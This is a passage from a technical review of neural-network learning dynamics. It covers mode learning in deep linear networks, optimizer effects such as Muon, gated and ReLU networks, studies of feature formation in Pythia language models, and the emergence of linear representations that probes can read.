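This comparison holds $s$ fixed, but in real data a higher input variance usually raises the mode strength too. If the output changes by $m$ for each unit of change in the input, then $s=md$. Suppose a prominent input pattern has a variance of 4 and a slope of 0.5, and a faint one has a variance of 1 and a slope of 1. Their mode strengths are 2 and 1, so the two-matrix network half-learns the prominent pattern at 1.55τ and the faint one at 3.45τ. Yet the faint pattern ends up with twice the weight in the finished network. One can't infer the order of learning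 from the finished network, since high input variance alone can make a network learn a pattern early.

The directions match exactly if the similarities among the inputs and the similarities among the outputs have the same underlying patterns. Rubruck and colleagues use this condition to study the bias term, a common feature of real networks that acts like an extra input that is always 1. In the four-item dataset, the bias term raises the strength of the living-thing mode from 2.65 to 5.92 and leaves the other modes unchanged. The living-thing mode's half-time falls from 1.49τ to 0.60τ.

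Linear networks with bias terms provably learn the average properties of the whole dataset first. Signs of the same early phase also appear in convolutional networks trained on images and in people who practised a category task for three days. Networks without bias terms can show this phase too, if their inputs have enough in common.

### When the directions do not match

In most real data, the directions in which the input varies do not match the modes. No general exact solution is known for this case, and finding one may be impossible. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) works out a simple version with one output, in which the input varies more along one direction than along all the others.

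The simulated network had 30 inputs and 50 hidden units. The inputs had a variance of 21 along one prominent direction and 1 along every other. The correct output depended on a different direction, about 73° from the prominent one. With one output, there is only one mode, so the exact solution for uncorrelated inputs would give a single S-shaped curve.

The network instead learned in two phases. After a plateau, its weights grew along the input-output correlation. The prominent direction dominates this correlation because it varies so much, so the weights were about 9° from that direction and about 64° from the correct one. Even so, the best weights along the correlation would remove about 70% of the initial loss. The weights then turned sharply towards the correct direction while the rest of the loss fell smoothly, without a second plateau.

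The early phase still follows the input-output correlation, as the theory predicts. But some of what the network learns in this phase is wrong, and it corrects these errors in the later phase. Watanabe and colleagues reduced the process to two equations that closely match the simulation. With several outputs and many unequal input directions, such corrections could involve several modes at once, and we can no longer fully predict when each mode is learned from the mode strengths alone.

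### Fine-tuning a trained model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The model starts with large weights and useful representations, so training is likely to be close to lazy. If it is, the learning curves should look quite different from those of a network trained from scratch.

Theorists describe lazy training with the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small update on one example changes the output for another. In the lazy limit this table stays fixed, and the error along each of its eigenvectors shrinks exponentially, without plateaus, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. The network can still learn some concepts before others, but that order comes from the representations it already has.

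Suppose a balanced network has finished training on the four living things, and we train a new output layer on its hidden activity while keeping the first layer fixed. The new layer is a single-matrix network whose inputs are the hidden patterns, and their variance along each mode equals the old mode strength. A new property that separates animals from plants reaches half strength at 0.40τ, and one that separates the canary from the salmon does so at 0.69τ. Making the second property ten times larger in the new data would not change its half-time, so the old data still determine the order.

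There is only limited evidence that language models behave like this. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the effect of one training example on another into three factors: how similarly the model treats the two examples, how large the prediction error is, and a normalization term. Ren found that the similarity factor, which comes from the neural tangent kernel, was relatively stable in a network trained on handwritten digits. The thesis uses the same framework to explain several effects of fine-tuning in language models. Its success there is consistent with nearly lazy training, but a stable kernel in a small digit network does not show that a language model's kernel is stable.

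Fine-tuning is not always lazy, either. In experiments on transfer learning, Ren first trained only a new output layer and then the whole network. The change in the internal features ranged from tiny to large, depending on how long the first step lasted. A longer first step leaves smaller errors to correct, so the features change less.

Dominé and colleagues found that their linear networks fine-tuned faster and better if the trained weights were rescaled to make $\lambda$ larger. They point out that low-rank adapters, a common tool for fine-tuning language models, are also products of two matrices, but they did not test whether such adapters learn in stages. The theory suggests that a fine-tuned model may acquire a new behaviour gradually, with no plateau or sudden drop, but this has not been established for language models.

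### Training methods that equalize the updates

Everything so far assumes that each weight changes in proportion to its gradient. Most large models are trained with other update rules. Adam, long the default, rescales the update for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the update for a whole weight matrix as a sum of patterns, like the modes of the data, and gives every pattern the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines how this affects the order of learning.

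Under plain gradient descent, the weight $a$ of a mode changes at the rate $b(s-ab)$. This is tiny when $b$ is tiny, which causes the plateau, and proportional to $s$ at first, which causes the order. Muon removes both effects by removing the size of the update. In a simplified version without momentum, and with aligned weights that start near zero, $a$ and $b$ both grow at a constant speed until their product reaches $s$. If that speed is 1, the strength of each mode is

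$$u(t)=\min(t^2,s).$$

All the modes grow together, and a mode is complete at time $\sqrt{s}$. For the four living things, this reverses the order:

| Mode | Half learned | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|
| Living thing | 1.15 | 1.63 |
| Animal or plant | 0.93 | 1.32 |
| Bird or fish, tree or flower | 0.71 | 1.00 |

(These times are not in units of τ, because the updates have a different scale.) At time 1, the network has fully learned to tell birds from fish but has learned only 58% of "animal or plant" and 38% of "living thing". Its temporary errors also change. The prediction that the salmon flies, which temporarily rises to 0.38 under gradient descent, drops to −0.26 here, because the network finishes learning the fine distinction before the broad ones that should offset it.

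Muon is fast partly because training no longer slows down near saddles, but this also means that the network never passes through the simpler solutions on the way. Dragutinović and colleagues derive a similar result for linear self-attention, where the simplified Muon learns all the heads at once rather than one at a time.

### Does the order matter for what a network learns?

To see whether this also happens in nonlinear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each image, whose position indicated the digit, so the network could use either the shape or the pixel. They tested it on images where the shape and the pixel indicated different digits. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, the network relied mostly on the shape. With Muon,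 it began using the pixel earlier and relied on it more by the end of training.

This resembles the linear theory if the shape is the stronger feature, but no one measured its strength in advance. Changing the pixel's brightness gave more convincing evidence. On images without the pixel, SGD did better than Muon when the pixel had been faint in training and worse when it had been bright. This would be expected if Muon learns both features and SGD favours the stronger one, which helps only when the stronger feature is the one that matters.

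Another experiment used a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources, connected through a shared hidden layer. Each input source had its own code for the same four numbers, and the task was always the same. Training covered 14 of the 49 possible pairs of input and output sources. SGD and the simplified Muon both learned these pairs perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also got the other 35 right. Its hidden layer had an approximate rank of four, the minimum for the task. Weights that serve many pairs receive larger gradients, so a shared solution grows faster than separate ones under SGD, an advantage that the simplified Muon removes.

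The third test used a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and then had to count in steps of −2. The model trained with SGD did this nearly as well as it counted in steps of 2, while those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW (a common variant of Adam) did poorly.

SGD's advantage disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and also when they added layer normalization or the feedforward layers that transformers normally have. Each of these changes makes the model more like a real language model, so the experiment shows that the choice of training method can matter, but not that it generally does. In a follow-up, AdamW learned the missing step when the researchers switched on the attention weights gradually. This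 suggests that order itself played a part, though the result depended heavily on the learning rate.

No one has derived how the modes evolve under Adam in general, because Adam rescales individual weights rather than modes. But a simplified version that keeps only the sign of each gradient behaves exactly like the simplified Muon in diagonal linear networks, where each weight belongs to a single mode. In the digit experiment, Adam could also do worse than SGD.

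Other groups have found benefits in learning everything at once. According to Dragutinović and colleagues, earlier work showed that Muon learns rare classes more evenly than gradient descent and rare facts better than Adam. Another group found that the 2019 language model GPT-2 memorized more when trained with Muon than with Adam or SGD. These results fit the idea that Muon gives weak patterns a larger share of the learning, whether those patterns are useful facts or noise.

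The experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues were small enough to finish within minutes. A direct comparison with SGD is difficult in large models because no one yet knows how to train them stably with it. DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from 2026, used Muon. If models like this also learn broad patterns before fine ones, the gradient-flow argument is not enough to explain why.

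## Does the order hold in nonlinear networks and language models?

Nonlinear networks usually learn simple patterns before complex ones, but researchers use "simple" in at least three senses, which sometimes conflict. For a few nonlinear networks, theorists can calculate when the network will learn each pattern. Most of the evidence on language models comes from training runs analyzed after they finished, and only some of it shows that models learn broad concepts before fine ones.

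### Gates that open linear pathways

A deep linear network cannot learn some very small tasks. One is XOR ("exclusive or"), in which two inputs are each +1 or −1 and the correct output is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Across the four possible examples, neither input correlates with the output, so the input-output correlation matrix is zero and a linear network has no modes to learn.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gets around this by adding gates to a deep linear network. A gate multiplies a group of units, or the connections between two groups, by 1 or 0, depending on the example. A pathway is a chain of weight matrices from an input to an output, and it is open when all its gates are 1. The network is linear for any single example, but different examples can open different pathways, so the network can compute nonlinear functions. Four pathways,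 each open for a different example, are enough to compute XOR.

The equations stay solvable because the researchers fix the gates in advance, as part of the dataset. A gate then affects training only by determining which examples count towards a pathway's statistics. Pathway $p$ has its own input-output correlation matrix,

$$\Sigma^{yx}(p) = \left\langle g_p\, y x^T \right\rangle,$$

where $g_p$ is 1 when the pathway is open and 0 when it is closed, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all examples. Each pathway trains like a deep linear network on the examples that open it, although pathways that are open together share the same remaining error. If the pathways' correlation matrices have matching singular vectors and the weights start aligned with them, the equations again separate into one set for each mode. For XOR, the solution closely tracked ten simulations of an ordinary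 ReLU network that started from small random weights.

### Why shared pathways tend to win

In a gated network, how fast a weight matrix learns depends on the mode strengths and on how many pathways run through it, because each pathway adds a term to its gradient. Suppose a network has ten input sources and ten output destinations, giving 100 tasks, one for each pair. Each example specifies a pair, and the network has to map that source to that destination while ignoring the other sources. The mapping is the same for every pair. The network could use a separate middle matrix for each task, or translate every source into a common hidden code and use one middle matrix for all of them.

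Let $M$ be the number of sources and $P$ the number of tasks that share a middle matrix. If $b_1$ is the strength of a mode in the first and last matrices and $b_2$ its strength in the middle one, then with uncorrelated inputs

$$\tau\frac{db_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\,b_1b_2\,(s-b_1^2b_2), \qquad \tau\frac{db_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,b_1^2\,(s-b_1^2b_2).$$

Separate pathways have $P=1$ and full sharing has $P=100$, so at equal weights, full sharing makes the outer matrices learn 10 times as fast and the middle matrix 100 times as fast.

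If a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown much. The bracket is then close to zero, so the separate pathways almost stop learning. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen call this a neural race.

Only a shared solution works on pairs the network hasn't been trained on, as in the experiment with seven input sources by Dragutinović and colleagues. In simulations with ten sources, the network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the pairs. With fewer pairs, sharing speeds up learning less.

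The threshold was similar for real images. The researchers transformed the inputs and outputs of two standard image datasets, for instance by rotating the images and permuting the labels, to create 10,000 tasks from handwritten digits and 1,600 from photographs. Networks that started from large weights learned the practised pairs equally well but failed on the others, because lazy training left each source with its own random code.

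A pattern that many tasks use can be learned sooner than an equally strong pattern that only one task uses, which is a second reason for broad patterns to come early. But these experiments supplied the right gates for each example, and an ordinary network has to find them.

### ReLU networks as gated networks

A ReLU unit already contains a gate, which is open when its weighted sum is positive and closed otherwise. The difficulty is that this gate depends on the weights, so it can change during training.

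Jarvis and colleagues define a rectified linear network as a gated network that gives the same output as a given ReLU network for every example and at every moment of training. One always exists, since the gates could copy the ReLU units one by one, but such a copy explains nothing. The method is useful when a few fixed gating patterns are enough to reproduce the ReLU network's output.

The first test adds a third input to XOR, with value $\Delta$ when the correct output is +1 and $-\Delta$ when it is −1. If $\Delta$ is above zero, a flat boundary can separate the two classes using the third input alone. The network can also solve the task without this shortcut by treating each example separately, as in plain XOR.

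The speeds of the two solutions follow from the pathway statistics. In the linear solution, one pathway is open for both positive examples, $(1,-1,\Delta)$ and $(-1,1,\Delta)$. Their first two coordinates cancel, which leaves a mode strength of $2\Delta/4 = \Delta/2$. In the XOR solution, each pathway is open for only one example, so nothing cancels, and the strength is the example's length divided by four, or $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. Some values are:

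| Δ | Linear solution | XOR solution | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | XOR |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | XOR |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | equal |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.52 | linear |

The two gated networks are equally fast at $\Delta=\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.82$. In simulations, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever gated network was faster, and it switched between them near this value. Below that value, the ReLU network learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked.

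The second test was closer to the semantic tasks. The network received an item and one of three contexts, and had to produce some properties that apply in every context and some in only one. A linear network cannot use context this way.

The ReLU network behaved like a gated network with one pathway that was always open and three that were each open in two of the three contexts. Each of these three produced some wrong properties, which the others cancelled. A pathway that is open in more contexts learns faster because it learns from more examples. A gated network with one pathway per context, the arrangement one might expect, learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network's loss curve. Jarvis and colleagues proved that, apart from symmetries such as reordering the units, only one gating pattern could match it. With four and five contexts, each pathway except the always-open one was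 again closed in just one context.

Adding a second hidden layer made the timing vary between runs, because the weights did not always align with the modes at the same point in training. In the gated version of this network, the always-open pathway aligned around epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the context-dependent pathways aligned only around epoch 12,000. The network still learned what the contexts had in common long before it learned the exceptions.

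The theory predicts these learning curves once the gates are known, but finding the gates is harder. Jarvis and colleagues worked some out by reasoning about the task and also tried a simple clustering method that recovers them from a ReLU network. If the gates come from a network that has already been trained, the theory explains the training run afterwards instead of predicting it. The researchers also warn that a gated network with many pathways would be as hard to interpret as the ReLU network.

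### Three meanings of "simple first"

Claims that networks learn simple things first can rest on any of these measures:

| Sense of "simple" | What comes first | What one has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest mode | patterns that account for the most variation | singular values of the data, or of each pathway's share of it |
| Low-order statistics | averages, then relations between two features, then among three or more | how many features a pattern involves at once |
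| Fewest units | functions that a narrow network can compute | the effective width needed in a given architecture |

In the dataset of four living things, only mode strength can produce an order. Every pattern is a correlation between one item and one property, and every mode needs exactly one hidden unit, so the other two measures are the same for all four modes.

The measures give conflicting results for parity. Suppose the input is a list of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the correct output is the product of three of them. A network given only those three numbers needs just a few units to compute the product, so the function is simple by the third measure. But the output is uncorrelated with every single input and every pair of inputs, so the input-output correlation matrix is zero and low-order statistics contain no information about the rule.

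*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies how hard such a rule is to discover. There are 161,700 ways to choose three inputs from 100, and a learner that can measure its gradients only approximately may be unable to distinguish them. It then needs either many diverse hidden features at the start or very precise gradients, which take many fresh examples to estimate. For non-negative starting weights, the number of independent features multiplied by the number of examples has to grow roughly as $D^{k-1}$, where $D$ is the number of inputs and $k$ the number in the product. With three relevant inputs, doubling the total number of inputs roughly quadruples the requirement. The analysis uses an idealised learner rather than ordinary gradient descent, but it shows that a compact function can still be hard to find.

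The XOR task with a third input separates the measures in another way. When $\Delta$ is 0.5, the linear solution is simpler by the second and third measures, because it needs fewer units and uses only correlations between one input and the output. But the ReLU network learns the XOR solution, which has stronger pathway modes. The XOR solution's four pathways are equally strong and grow together, so the network never passes through the two-unit linear solution.

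*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) had earlier suggested a much stricter rule. Its experiment joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Scrambling the digits across images reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling the vehicles made no difference.

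The race between pathways may explain this. Once the network has used the digit to remove most of the error, little gradient is left for learning about vehicles. By the same reasoning, the network relies on the feature that reduces the error faster, but the later results of Jarvis and colleagues show that this feature is not always simpler in the usual sense. Predicting which of two features a network will use therefore requires knowing how quickly each reduces the error under the training method in use.

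### Low-order statistics in images and text

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested the second meaning directly. The first-order statistics of a set of images are its average pixel values, the second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and so on. They trained image classifiers normally and, at many points during training, tested them on images with altered statistics.

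In one test, researchers gave images from one class the low-order statistics of another. For example, a picture of a Pekinese dog can take on the pixel statistics of goldfish pictures and still look like a dog with a reddish tint. Between roughly steps 16 and 4,096 of training, the classifiers tended to assign these altered images to the new class, most often around step 512. In a second test, the researchers generated images that matched the averages and pairwise relations of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The networks classified these fairly well at first, even when people could recognize nothing in them, but got worse later in training.

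Their explanation for this sequence is heuristic. One can write the expected loss as a sum of terms, one for each order of statistics. The coefficients shrink rapidly as the order increases, so low-order terms should matter most at the start of training. This argument predicts which statistics the network learns first, but not when it learns them.

The idea carries over to text. Belrose and colleagues proved that the moments of a text, encoded as lists of ones and zeros, correspond to the frequencies of short sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest are unigram frequencies, which record how often each token occurs, and bigram frequencies, which record how often one token follows another. The researchers generated artificial text from these frequencies and tested Pythia on it, a family of language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training.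 The models first got better at predicting this text, then worse as their predictions came to fit real language. Late in training they got better again, because they had learned to infer the statistics of the text they were given.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interactions among more than two tokens. They built transformers whose depth limits how many tokens can interact at once. One layer captures interactions between two tokens, two layers up to three, and three layers up to five. They trained these models on Wikipedia text, then used them to generate "clones" of the text that kept only the interactions up to a chosen order.

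They then trained a standard transformer with four attention blocks to fill in missing words in the real text, and measured its loss on the clones. For about the first 20 epochs, it improved at nearly the same rate on all of them. After about 60 epochs, its loss levelled off on the low-order clones but kept falling on the high-order ones. The transformer therefore continued to learn complex interactions after it had stopped learning simple ones.

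A smaller experiment had clearer stages. Rende and colleagues generated artificial sequences with interactions among four tokens and trained one of their three-layer models on them. The model's loss plateaued at the lowest loss possible with two-token interactions, then at the lowest possible with three-token interactions. They had obtained these values separately by fitting models limited to two- or three-token interactions, so the heights of the plateaus were predictable, but not their timing. The last layer changed first, then the middle layer, then the first.

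These experiments establish that networks learn patterns in order of statistical complexity, which is different from order of breadth. For example, "Angeles" often follows "Los". This bigram is a very low-order pattern, but it is narrow because it involves only two specific tokens. A story written in the past tense also tends to stay in the past tense, which is a broad pattern but can depend on words far apart.

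### When features form in the Pythia models

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked individual features inside two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 public snapshots, taking all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of the 143,000-step run.

Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary had up to 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one, and they mostly studied a middle layer of each. For a given input, a feature is equally active in every snapshot, but its direction and length can differ between snapshots. The feature's length should shrink almost to zero in snapshots that don't contain it, so the length shows when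 the feature forms.

Most features followed one of two courses. Some were already present in the random starting weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. A feature's direction before step 1,000 was also nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, and it rotated more slowly from then on. The step-1,000 timing is approximate because the public snapshots jump from step 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually.

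The loss had already fallen a long way before the turning point. Ge and colleagues found that the models' predictions nearly matched the true unigram and bigram frequencies early in training, when the loss was close to the lowest value a model can reach using these frequencies alone. This fits the earlier results on Pythia and means that a model can improve a great deal before most of its lasting features exist.

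To see whether simpler features came first, they took 100 random features that formed during training in the smaller model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to rate the feature's complexity from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a single word or token, a 3 meant something like a phrase or category, and a 5 meant a theme that united many different contexts. More complex features tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.31. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

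Features with known functions gave a clearer order. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that depend on wider context. Induction depends on information about previous tokens, so this order partly reflects which parts must form first. The linear theory has no such dependence because its modes grow independently.

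Ge and colleagues described training runs that were already complete and did not calculate the turning point from the training text. Their scale also ranks a single word as the simplest kind of feature, whereas the linear theory places a single item at the fine end of the hierarchy. Their result therefore supports the claim that models learn simple features first, but "simple" in this sense could be the opposite of "broad".

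### Do broad categories come before fine ones?

Other studies of Pythia models also found that features become broader during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared snapshots taken after about 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 136,000). A typical early feature responded to the letters "ans" in words such as "vans". Later features responded to whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this shift continued after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and found that features for particular tokens changed into features for broader concepts.

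Studies that look at categories directly tend to find the reverse. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) used WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories, to group the labels of image classifiers into broader classes. The classifiers reached 95% of their best accuracy on the broad classes well before they did on the fine ones. Broad classes are easier to guess because there are fewer of them, so the study also tried random groups of the same size. The networks did significantly better on the WordNet groups early in training, which suggests they were learning real similarities between the classes.

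Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, found a similar order in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. The models learned the most abstract, global patterns first and local dependencies later. They initially applied the global patterns too widely, and further training gradually corrected this. The deep linear network makes the same kind of error when it temporarily predicts that the salmon flies.

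*ExpertLens* (2025) looked for units that respond to particular concepts in a Pythia language model with 12 billion parameters. Related concepts such as "dog" and "cat" shared some of these units with each other and with "animal". This hierarchy seemed to settle early in training, around step 4,000, but that timing does not show whether the model separated animals from other things before it separated dogs from cats.

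Some of the conflict comes from measuring different things. In the four-item dataset, each item has its own input unit, so a canary and a salmon have different inputs before training begins. The network has to learn which properties the items share, and it learns the broad patterns first. A language model also receives a distinct code for each token. A feature that detects one token needs little more than that code, so it can form early even if the model has learned nothing specific about what the token means.

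A language model could learn bigram statistics before more complex ones and still learn the broad patterns within them first. The table of which tokens follow which has its own modes, and the strongest may well separate large grammatical classes, such as words that come before nouns and words that come before verbs. Testing this would require computing the table's modes and tracking each one through training.

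### Calculating the order from the data

The best evidence that a theory can forecast learning times in ordinary nonlinear networks comes from experiments on non-language data. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) derived an approximate formula that uses only simple statistics of the data to assign an eigenvalue to each of a family of polynomial functions of the input. The study then trained three-layer ReLU networks on these polynomials, with either random inputs or images, and recorded how long the networks took to learn each polynomial.

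The learning times closely followed the inverse square root of the predicted eigenvalue, so a function with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about ten times as long to learn. This has the same form as the linear theory, where learning time is proportional to $1/s$ and $s$ is the square root of an eigenvalue. The networks were trained in the rich regime, so the result is not limited to lazy training. However, each network learned a single polynomial, which is simpler than learning many concepts at once.

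To apply the exact solution to text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning the words that come before. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average. They show that training a simplified model on this table with squared error is the problem the exact solution describes, so the model learns the table's strongest modes first.

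They compared this prediction with a two-layer transformer trained on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The first mode of the table separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. By epoch 20, the transformer had learned which words belonged to the broad groups of animals and plants. It learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. The order matched the prediction, but the sentences had a clear built-in hierarchy.

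Concepts were harder to find in the modes of real text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis computed the modes of two small tables, one from children's stories and one from Wikipedia, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. Most individual modes had no meaning a person could name. Recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, months and numbers, appeared only when they combined the signs of five to seven modes. A concept that spreads over several modes has no single learning time, even in the exact solution. For the language model GPT-2, the full table would have taken too much computation, so they worked backwards from the trained model's vectors, and that part of the work only describes the trained model.

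A forecast for a real language model must also account for cross-entropy, the loss these models use. Its gradient at the start of training depends on how often each context occurs and how likely each next word is, while the table records only whether a word ever follows a context. The table that best describes the finished model may therefore be the wrong one for calculating early learning times. Zhao and Thrampoulidis acknowledge that how training proceeds under cross-entropy is poorly understood even in simple models.

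Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it, is much closer to the solvable case. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solved the training of a close approximation to it in *Closed-form training dynamics reveal learned features and linear structure in word2vec-like models*. The approximate model learns its modes one after another, and the solution gives the whole course of learning from the statistics of the text and the training settings. One can therefore compute the strengths of the modes from real text and calculate when the model will learn each one.

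Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain why such modes should run from broad to fine. They measured how much more often pairs of words occur near each other than they would by chance. On average, this excess falls steadily with the distance between the words in WordNet, so "tree" is more strongly associated with "plant" than with "organism". They proved that, for any regular binary tree with this property, the leading modes separate large branches before small ones.

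In their example of seven words, the association falls by about 70% with each step through the tree. The four largest eigenvalues are then:

| What the mode separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all seven words alike) | 3.5 |
| Plants from animals | 2.7 |
| Birds from fish | 1.8 |
| Flowers from trees | 1.8 |

If a word2vec-like model learned only these seven words, starting from small weights, it would separate plants from animals in about two thirds of the time it needs to separate birds from fish. A real vocabulary has thousands of words, and the modes of the full table may differ from those of this small part.

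Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern in word2vec vectors for many such trees, and also in Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. In Gemma they used the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token, and these matched the theory much better than shuffled words did. This is a successful prediction about a language model, because the theory fixed the pattern in advance. But it concerns only the finished model, and learning the concepts in a different order could have produced the same final arrangement. Nava and Wyart say that extending the theory to transformer training remains a challenge.

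Experiments can also show that data statistics control when networks learn concepts, without providing a formula for the timing. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that language models go through three phases as they learn to compare entities. In controlled training runs, changing the composition of the data changed which phases appeared and when. OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text, went through the same phases. Only the controlled runs are evidence that the data affects the phases, because the study did not vary the OLMo-2 models' training data.

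## When a concept becomes a direction that a probe can read

As a network learns a distinction, its outputs start to reflect it and its internal activity starts to encode it. The activity may also come to represent the distinction along one direction that is the same in every context. These changes can happen at different times. Many AI safety tools need this consistent direction, which a network may lack even when its outputs are correct and its activity encodes the distinction.

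The eight-item dataset, with a male and a female of each kind, shows how far apart the events can be. As in the four-item dataset, the hidden patterns begin at right angles to one another if every mode starts at the same small strength. A classifier trained on all eight patterns could already tell males from females. But the step from female canary to male canary is at right angles to the step from female salmon to male salmon, so there is no common direction for sex. The exact solution, with a starting strength of 0.001, gives this timetable:

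| Time | Cosine between the steps for two species | Share of the distinction in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05% |
| 0.75τ | 0.83 | 1% |
| 1.16τ | 0.96 | 5% |
| 1.90τ | 0.996 | 50% |

The cosine is 1 for two steps in the same direction, 0 for steps at right angles and −1 for opposite steps. The direction is nearly consistent while the outputs for males and females barely differ.

Correct outputs can also come without a common direction, as they did after lazy training in the experiments with shared pathways.

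### Why probes and steering need a consistent direction

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's internal activity, usually by measuring how far the activity lies along one direction. Researchers train probes on examples they can label, such as obvious lies, and hope to use them where they have no labels. Activation steering adds a vector along a concept direction to the activity, to push the model towards the concept or away from it. Both methods fail if the direction changes between contexts. (Even a reliable direction for deception would show only that the model has the concept, not that deceiving is its goal.)

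Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how much such a change costs. In their example, the concept is shape (square or circle) and the context is colour (red or blue). They take the step in average activity from circle to square, once among red shapes and once among blue ones, and call the cosine between the two steps "abstraction", a term from neuroscience. If a probe learns shape from red examples only, its error rate on blue ones is about

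$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the abstraction, $d$ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and $\sigma$ is the spread of blue examples along the probe's direction. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The formula also assumes that the probe's threshold is reset for blue shapes.

If $d=4\sigma$, the error is 2% at an abstraction of 1, 16% at 0.5 and 50% at 0. At −0.5 it is 84%, because the probe points the wrong way. A new probe trained on the blue shapes could still classify nearly all of them correctly, so the information is present in every case.

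Transfer below chance also occurs in real brains. Yang and colleagues analysed neural recordings from macaques that looked at tables, boats, animals and fruit. They used probes to detect whether an object has limbs, counting table legs as limbs. When transferred between natural and artificial objects, these probes were only 37% accurate in a mid-level visual area, but 60% accurate in a later one.

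### How the directions line up during training

The solvable case is a linear network with two weight matrices. Its inputs and its correct outputs each consist of an average, a part that depends on shape, a part that depends on colour, and an interaction, which depends on the combination. The hidden activity has the same four parts. Among red shapes, the step from circle to square is twice the shape part plus twice the interaction. Among blue shapes it is twice the shape part minus twice the interaction. If the parts are at right angles to one another, the abstraction is

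$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},$$

where $\nu$ is the squared size of the interaction divided by that of the shape part. The interaction is therefore noise for anyone who wants a single direction for shape.

Yang and colleagues make two main assumptions. The inputs, the correct outputs and the starting activity must all have this symmetrical structure, and the output layer must always be the best possible one for the current hidden activity, as if it learned much faster than the first layer. A penalty also keeps the output weights small. Each part of the hidden activity then grows independently. If $h$ is its squared size, in units set by the penalty, and $x$ and $y$ are the squared sizes of the same part in the inputs and in the correct outputs, then

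$$\frac{dh}{dt} = c\,xy\,\frac{h}{(1+h)^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Integrating gives the exact solution

$$F(h(t)) = F(h(0)) + c\,xy\,t, \qquad F(h) = \tfrac12h^2+2h+\ln h.$$

While $h$ is small, the logarithm dominates and $h$ grows exponentially. If the shape part is stronger than the interaction in the data, its lead widens quickly and the abstraction rises towards 1. Once $h$ is large, the squared term dominates and $h$ grows only as the square root of time. The shape part slows down first, so the interaction partly catches up and the abstraction falls again. It settles at

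$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_X\nu_Y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_X\nu_Y}},$$

where $\nu_X$ and $\nu_Y$ are the values of $\nu$ for the inputs and for the correct outputs. With uncorrelated inputs, the earlier exact solution leads to the same final value.

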